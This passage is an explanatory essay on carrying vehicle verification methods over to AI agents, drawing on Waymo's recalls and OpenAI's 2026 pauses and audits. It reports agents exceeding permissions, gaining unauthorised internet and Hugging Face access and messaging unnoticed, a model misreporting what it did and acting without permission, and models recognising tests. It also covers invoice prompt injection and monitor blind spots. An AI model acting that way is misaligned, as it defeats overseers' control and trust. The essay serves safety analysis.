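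On 19 November Waymo filed two further recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where police officers direct traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company had finished an update for the junctions but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a car news site that cites the filings. The article counts eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. The junction recall followed a crash on 8 May in which a robotaxi obeyed an officer's signal to stop, then lost sight of him behind passing traffic and moved off.

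The public record at the beginning of December 2026 gives this picture:

| Recall | Vehicles | Correction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | Software installed by 17 November 2025 | Violations continued, and NHTSA is investigating whether the remedy works |
| Flooded roads | 3,791 | Restricted operation since 20 April 2026 | Interim restriction, with no final remedy described |
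| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software installed by 29 June 2026 | Cars entered construction zones again, and freeway service is suspended |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now | Remedy in development |
| Police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software installed by 6 November 2026 | Update complete |

In three of the five cases, the cars have the corrected software, but a regulator also needs to know whether the remedy works. The school-bus and construction-zone updates reached every affected vehicle, yet incidents of the same general kind followed.

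To get its freeway permission back, Waymo has to prove to the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The company may test freeway driving outside California with people behind the wheel. The amount of testing needed depends on how often the DMV will tolerate cars entering closed zones. To support a claim that the cars enter fewer than one closed zone in 1,000, they would have to pass about 3,000 different zones without entering any.

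## Applying the method to general-purpose AI agents

California's DMV can define a closed freeway lane, but it is much harder to set a comparable boundary for an AI agent that works with files, websites and other programs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), on which more than 100 conference participants gave feedback, defines an *AI agent* as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Its definitions of verification and validation match those engineers use for cars. Developers usually build such an agent from a language model, which produces text, and software that turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file.

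### What the old terms mean for an agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the company's purchase records and writes a list of payments for an employee to approve.

| Notion | Braking car | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Sensors, software, brakes and tyres | Model, instructions, tools and permissions |
| ODD | Dry road, at most 15 m/s | Authorised tasks and access: checking invoices, reading purchase records, writing one list |
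| Disturbance | The detector misses an obstacle | An invoice contains text that tries to give the agent orders |
| Specification | The car stops before it touches the obstacle | Every listed payment matches a purchase, and no supplier's bank details reach an outsider |

Two agents that use the same model can still be different systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *configuration drift* for changes to the system around an unchanged model that make earlier audit results outdated. Adding a tool, loosening a filter or changing the instructions can be enough to make them outdated.

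Shakeri's way of writing an ODD only partly applies to general-purpose agents. A program outside the model can enforce "output = payment list" by blocking access to everything else, but enforcing "task = invoice check" is harder because somebody has to interpret each step to decide whether it belongs to the task.

Only part of a general-purpose agent's specification can be written formally. An engineer can write "the payment equals the recorded price" as a formula, but not "ask an employee if something looks odd". Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had told to report its results only internally. The model was working on a public benchmark whose instructions called for participants to publish their results, and it did so. Whether publishing violates the specification depends on a further rule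 about whose instructions take priority.

### Adding one tool

At first, the invoice agent has no way to send anything out of the company. Its tools can only read invoices, read purchase records and write a list that only employees can open. These limits give a short proof that the agent reveals no bank details outside the company. If the access controls work, the proof holds whatever the model writes, even after it reads a malicious invoice.

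The company then adds an email tool so that the agent can ask suppliers about discrepancies. The model hasn't changed, but the proof no longer holds, and the claim now depends on how the model behaves. Like the higher speed and the wet road, the email tool and the ability to read bank details are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

Suppose one invoice in 1,000 contains text meant to give the agent instructions, and the agent follows 2% of these texts. If it checks 50,000 invoices a year, it will follow about one a year. Before the change, the result was a wrong entry on a list that an employee checks. Now it may be an email containing another supplier's bank details.

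There is also far more to test. An agent with three tools can make 20 calls in about 3.5 billion different sequences. A fourth tool raises this to 1.1 trillion, not counting differences in what the agent writes in each call.

The company could restrict the tool, much as a developer can limit speed on wet roads. For example, the agent could decide only whether to send a query, while an ordinary program fills in the invoice number and sends the query to the address on record. The agent would then have no place to put bank details, and engineers could repair the proof. But the agent also couldn't ask a supplier anything the form doesn't provide for, and if the form is enough, the company might not need a language model.

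### A bounded machine for each task

Yoav Hollander (2025) would extend this kind of restriction to whole tasks. He proposes that people ask a highly capable AI to design and verify a bounded "machine-for-X", such as an autonomous vehicle, instead of asking it to do task X itself. Hollander helped to invent coverage-driven verification and works for Foretellix, which sells verification tools for automated vehicles, so he has a commercial interest in the spread of such methods.

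An agent must not be allowed to improve itself without control, and every new version has to go through the same verification again. That means simulating many scenarios, measuring coverage and producing a safety case that people can audit. Human operators can veto deployment.

To match the invoices, an AI might write a conventional program, which engineers test on old invoices and then freeze. The program only compares numbers, so text addressed to an AI has no effect on it. The test results also remain relevant because the program no longer changes.

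Hollander acknowledges that the method still relies on the AI obeying, and on incentives that deter AIs from colluding. He also expects only partial assurance when competitors are in a hurry. An AI could deliberately hide a fault in the machine it builds, so engineers would have to examine the program as if an untrusted supplier had written it. Many people also use agents for tasks they cannot specify in advance. One of Hollander's examples is a "machine" for curing cancer, which would be much harder to specify completely than one for invoices.

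### Coverage maps and known-good checkpoints

Hollander's other proposals concern the model itself. In Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"*, he describes a "rewind-fix-check loop" for a developer whose model has misbehaved. The loop uses *checkpoints* (copies of the model saved during training) and a coverage map whose cells might combine the kind of operation, the person who requested it and how the model should react.

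1. The developer returns to a checkpoint from before the problem arose.
2. Engineers create training material for each cell, such as stories about how an AI should handle a conflict between instructions.
3. They test the model, record the results by cell, and train it further on the general area of each failure.
4. The model goes through long reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for completing tasks, and engineers test every cell again.
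5. If problems have returned, engineers repair the trained model where possible. Otherwise they correct the copy from before reinforcement learning and repeat that training.
6. The developer decides whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. Hollander proposes adding the explicit map. Each failure leads to new cells and checks, and the map records what nobody has tested. He calls the proposal "reasoning by analogy" from chips and vehicles, and reports no trial of it on a language model.

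A rough calculation shows how much testing is needed. Ten kinds of operation, five kinds of requester and four expected reactions make 200 cells. By the rule of 3/n, 300 runs without a failure in each cell, or 60,000 in total, support a failure rate below 1% per cell. That many runs is feasible, but an agent with a 1% failure rate and 1,000 tasks a day would fail ten times a day. Supporting a rate below one in a million in each cell would take 600 million runs.

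Engineers looking for a good checkpoint to return to may choose one that already misbehaves, but too rarely for their tests to catch. If the last of 32 checkpoints misbehaves, and the misbehaviour persists once it has appeared, they can find the first bad one by halving the range five times. At 300 runs per check, this takes 1,500 runs, and each check has a 95% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs. But if the behaviour occurs in only 0.1% of runs at an early checkpoint, that checkpoint has a 74% chance of passing. Hollander's remedy is to test thoroughly as training proceeds, so that engineers who need to go back have stronger evidence that a checkpoint is good.

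He also wants engineers to look for missing checks. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages for months before anyone noticed, which he attributes to a missing check rather than a lenient one. In the case of the model that published its results, he notes that OpenAI's written rules did give the staff's instructions priority over instructions found in a task. Based on public information, which he warns may mislead him, it seems that OpenAI marked this kind of conflict for testing but never tested it.

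Some of the incidents began with tasks that were accidentally impossible. Hollander therefore suggests rewarding models for reporting such tasks and making sure they always have a working channel to a human. To catch problems a model doesn't report, he wants it checked by a model of a different origin. If two monitors each miss 10% of violations, 1% will get past both when their errors are independent, but up to 10% will when they make the same mistakes.

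### No agreed boundary and no disturbance model

A general-purpose system can perform a wide range of tasks, and nobody has agreed on how to divide them into cells, so even a map with 200 cells may lack the one that matters. Filling in the map for the model alone would also not be enough. Brundage and colleagues note that a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm in an agent that makes a long series of tool calls.

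Hollander would start with a rough map and refine it as testing and incidents reveal new dimensions. He would also verify each configuration separately, including those a company uses only for training or internal work. Vehicle developers proceed this way, and it works acceptably if early failures are small. Following the invoice example, a company can also define the ODD by permissions instead of topics.

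A truck leaves its operational design domain (ODD) when snow begins to fall, but an agent may leave its ODD through its own actions, by exceeding its permissions to help it finish a task. Several of OpenAI's incidents in 2026 were of this kind, so engineers have to test whether the permissions hold.

The second objection is that nobody has a model of how likely an agent's disturbances are. For cars, traffic recordings provide at least a starting point. The invoice agent's disturbances include texts written by people who want to deceive it. If 300 known texts of this kind have no effect, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar texts would work. That limit may not hold for the different texts that fraudsters will write when their first ones fail.

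Without such a model, engineers can still find and repair failures, but they can't predict how often the agent will fail next year. The same limit applies to OpenAI's adversarial audits, in which AI agents try to provoke violations, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on an article that OpenAI published on 3 December. The audit results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how common a problem is in real use.

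Logs of real use can show how often routine tasks occur. They are less useful for rare tasks and for more capable models, which people give different work.

Hollander intends his loop only for models that already behave well in most situations. He writes that defending against a model that is already misaligned is more like security than safety, and "extremely hard".

### When a model recognises the test

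A language model may detect signs that a test setting is artificial, such as an implausibly tidy mailbox, and change its behaviour even if nobody intended it to. A car's braking distance, by contrast, is the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars did behave differently in emissions tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

Let f be the failure rate in real use and r the share of tests that the model recognises. If it never fails a test it recognises, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, the failure rate in testing is

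(1 − r) × f

After 300 clean runs, testers can be 95% confident that the model fails less than 1% of tests. But suppose it never fails a test it recognises. If it recognises half the tests, its failure rate on the others may be as high as 2%, and if it recognises 90% of them, that rate may be 10%. At 99%, the clean runs don't rule out any failure rate. Testers usually don't know what share of tests the model recognises, because it can recognise a test without writing that it has.

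Hollander concedes that covering a model's behaviour is not enough if the model recognises tests and adapts to them, and that developers then need monitoring and containment. One of his three replies for other cases is that strategic deception probably develops gradually, so tests might detect it before it is fully formed. Engineers could run pairs of tests on successive checkpoints, identical except for signs of oversight, and check whether the difference in failure rates grows. If a checkpoint fails 10 of 1,000 runs with such signs and 30 of 1,000 without them, the difference is about three times its standard error, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

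He also argues that many separate cues distinguish a test from real work. Engineers can measure how easily a program tells the two apart, then remove the most revealing cues. Finally, he replies that tests of monitors and containment don't need to pass for real work, because a monitor should catch a planted violation whether or not the model detects the test.

Hollander notes that the first reply fails if a model works out the deception all at once while reasoning about a task, or if even early versions recognise the paired tests. Removing cues helps only with cues that somebody has found, and a monitor that catches planted violations may miss the ones a capable model would devise.

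A model that recognizes a test can also look less safe than it is. РБК-Україна reports an OpenAI study of *metagaming*, in which models reason about how they are being tested or graded. Models that did this more often were more likely to heed warnings in real work than in similar tests, so those tests gave false alarms. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with adversarial audits and observation of models at work. These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement between them adds some confidence in their results, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

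### OpenAI's pauses and restarts in 2026

OpenAI first described a full repair cycle on 20 July 2026. During limited internal use, a model that could work alone for long periods had taken unwanted actions that the existing tests did not cover. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately.

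Engineers then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones, but gives no figures. It restored limited access and observed no serious violation over the following weeks. Replaying the incidents that guided a repair is weak evidence of how well the repair will handle new failures.

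In the same month, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several pauses followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, sets out the conditions for the first three in this table:

| What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|
| Research jobs in which the most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | A more secure way to run code, and a separate review of each job |
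| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks | Better protected research environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs first, checks of the safeguards and more evidence of alignment |
| Training of the most capable models, from September to 1 October | Repairs to the defences and no internet access |

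Reviewing each job separately is a kind of change-impact analysis, and it allowed harmless work to continue sooner. OpenAI set stricter conditions for Astra, a forthcoming model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities, and required monitoring whenever the model used tools, not only in training and tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

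Despite these measures, a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then paused training again and had teams of agents attack its defences, which exposed further flaws that it says it fixed before resuming. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had also found weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October.

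OpenAI made a separate decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which the company's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Regression tests are meant to detect this kind of decline between versions. OpenAI hopes to train later versions from the same base model, which resembles Hollander's return to an earlier checkpoint. At the time of the announcement, it was not yet known whether those versions would be any better.

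### Safety cases before training continues

The developer of an AI agent has to make a first approval decision before a finished version exists, because the model already uses tools during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's September incident happened during training. A car under development, by contrast, can stay in the garage until its developer has approved it for the road. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that companies use safety cases to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

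On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with the most capable models. 卜 describes the guidelines in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The documentation covers training for alignment, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run.

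The dissenting report guards against the confirmation bias that Leveson criticised, but its author works for the same company and may overlook the same problems as colleagues. OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected training run as soon as a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case. Permission to train would then last only as long as the assumptions behind it hold.

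*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, points out that the guidelines do not cover deployment. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Such a threshold is useful only if the measurement also detects recognition that the model does not express.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In ODD expansion terms, a more capable model is a new system that also takes on new tasks, so a "no worse than before" argument has little support. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also notes that a safety case applies only to a given context. The context of a general-purpose agent is hard to state.

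According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before its release. It also trained its frontier models without live internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification.

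OpenAI still approves its own justifications. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) described a proposal by the company's leaders for common standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards. It would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between companies.

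### Checking from outside

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an outside audit can justify. Some of them work for organisations that carry out such audits, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. Their readiness estimates are from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a system, and some internal information | Achievable |
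| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the system's internals, samples of training logs, safety cases and staff interviews | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the models, and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect deliberate deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because auditors can learn little about an internal model with wider permissions from a well-controlled public product. The reassuring record in OpenAI's July report, for example, concerned one model in limited use, while other agents were causing a serious incident elsewhere.

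They also want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true. An audit's finding that the invoice agent could not reveal bank details would lapse the day the company added the email tool.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers.

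*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them. The duration and access resemble AAL-2, but Apollo will examine only these claims, not the whole company.

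The assessors also have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to match a competitor's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
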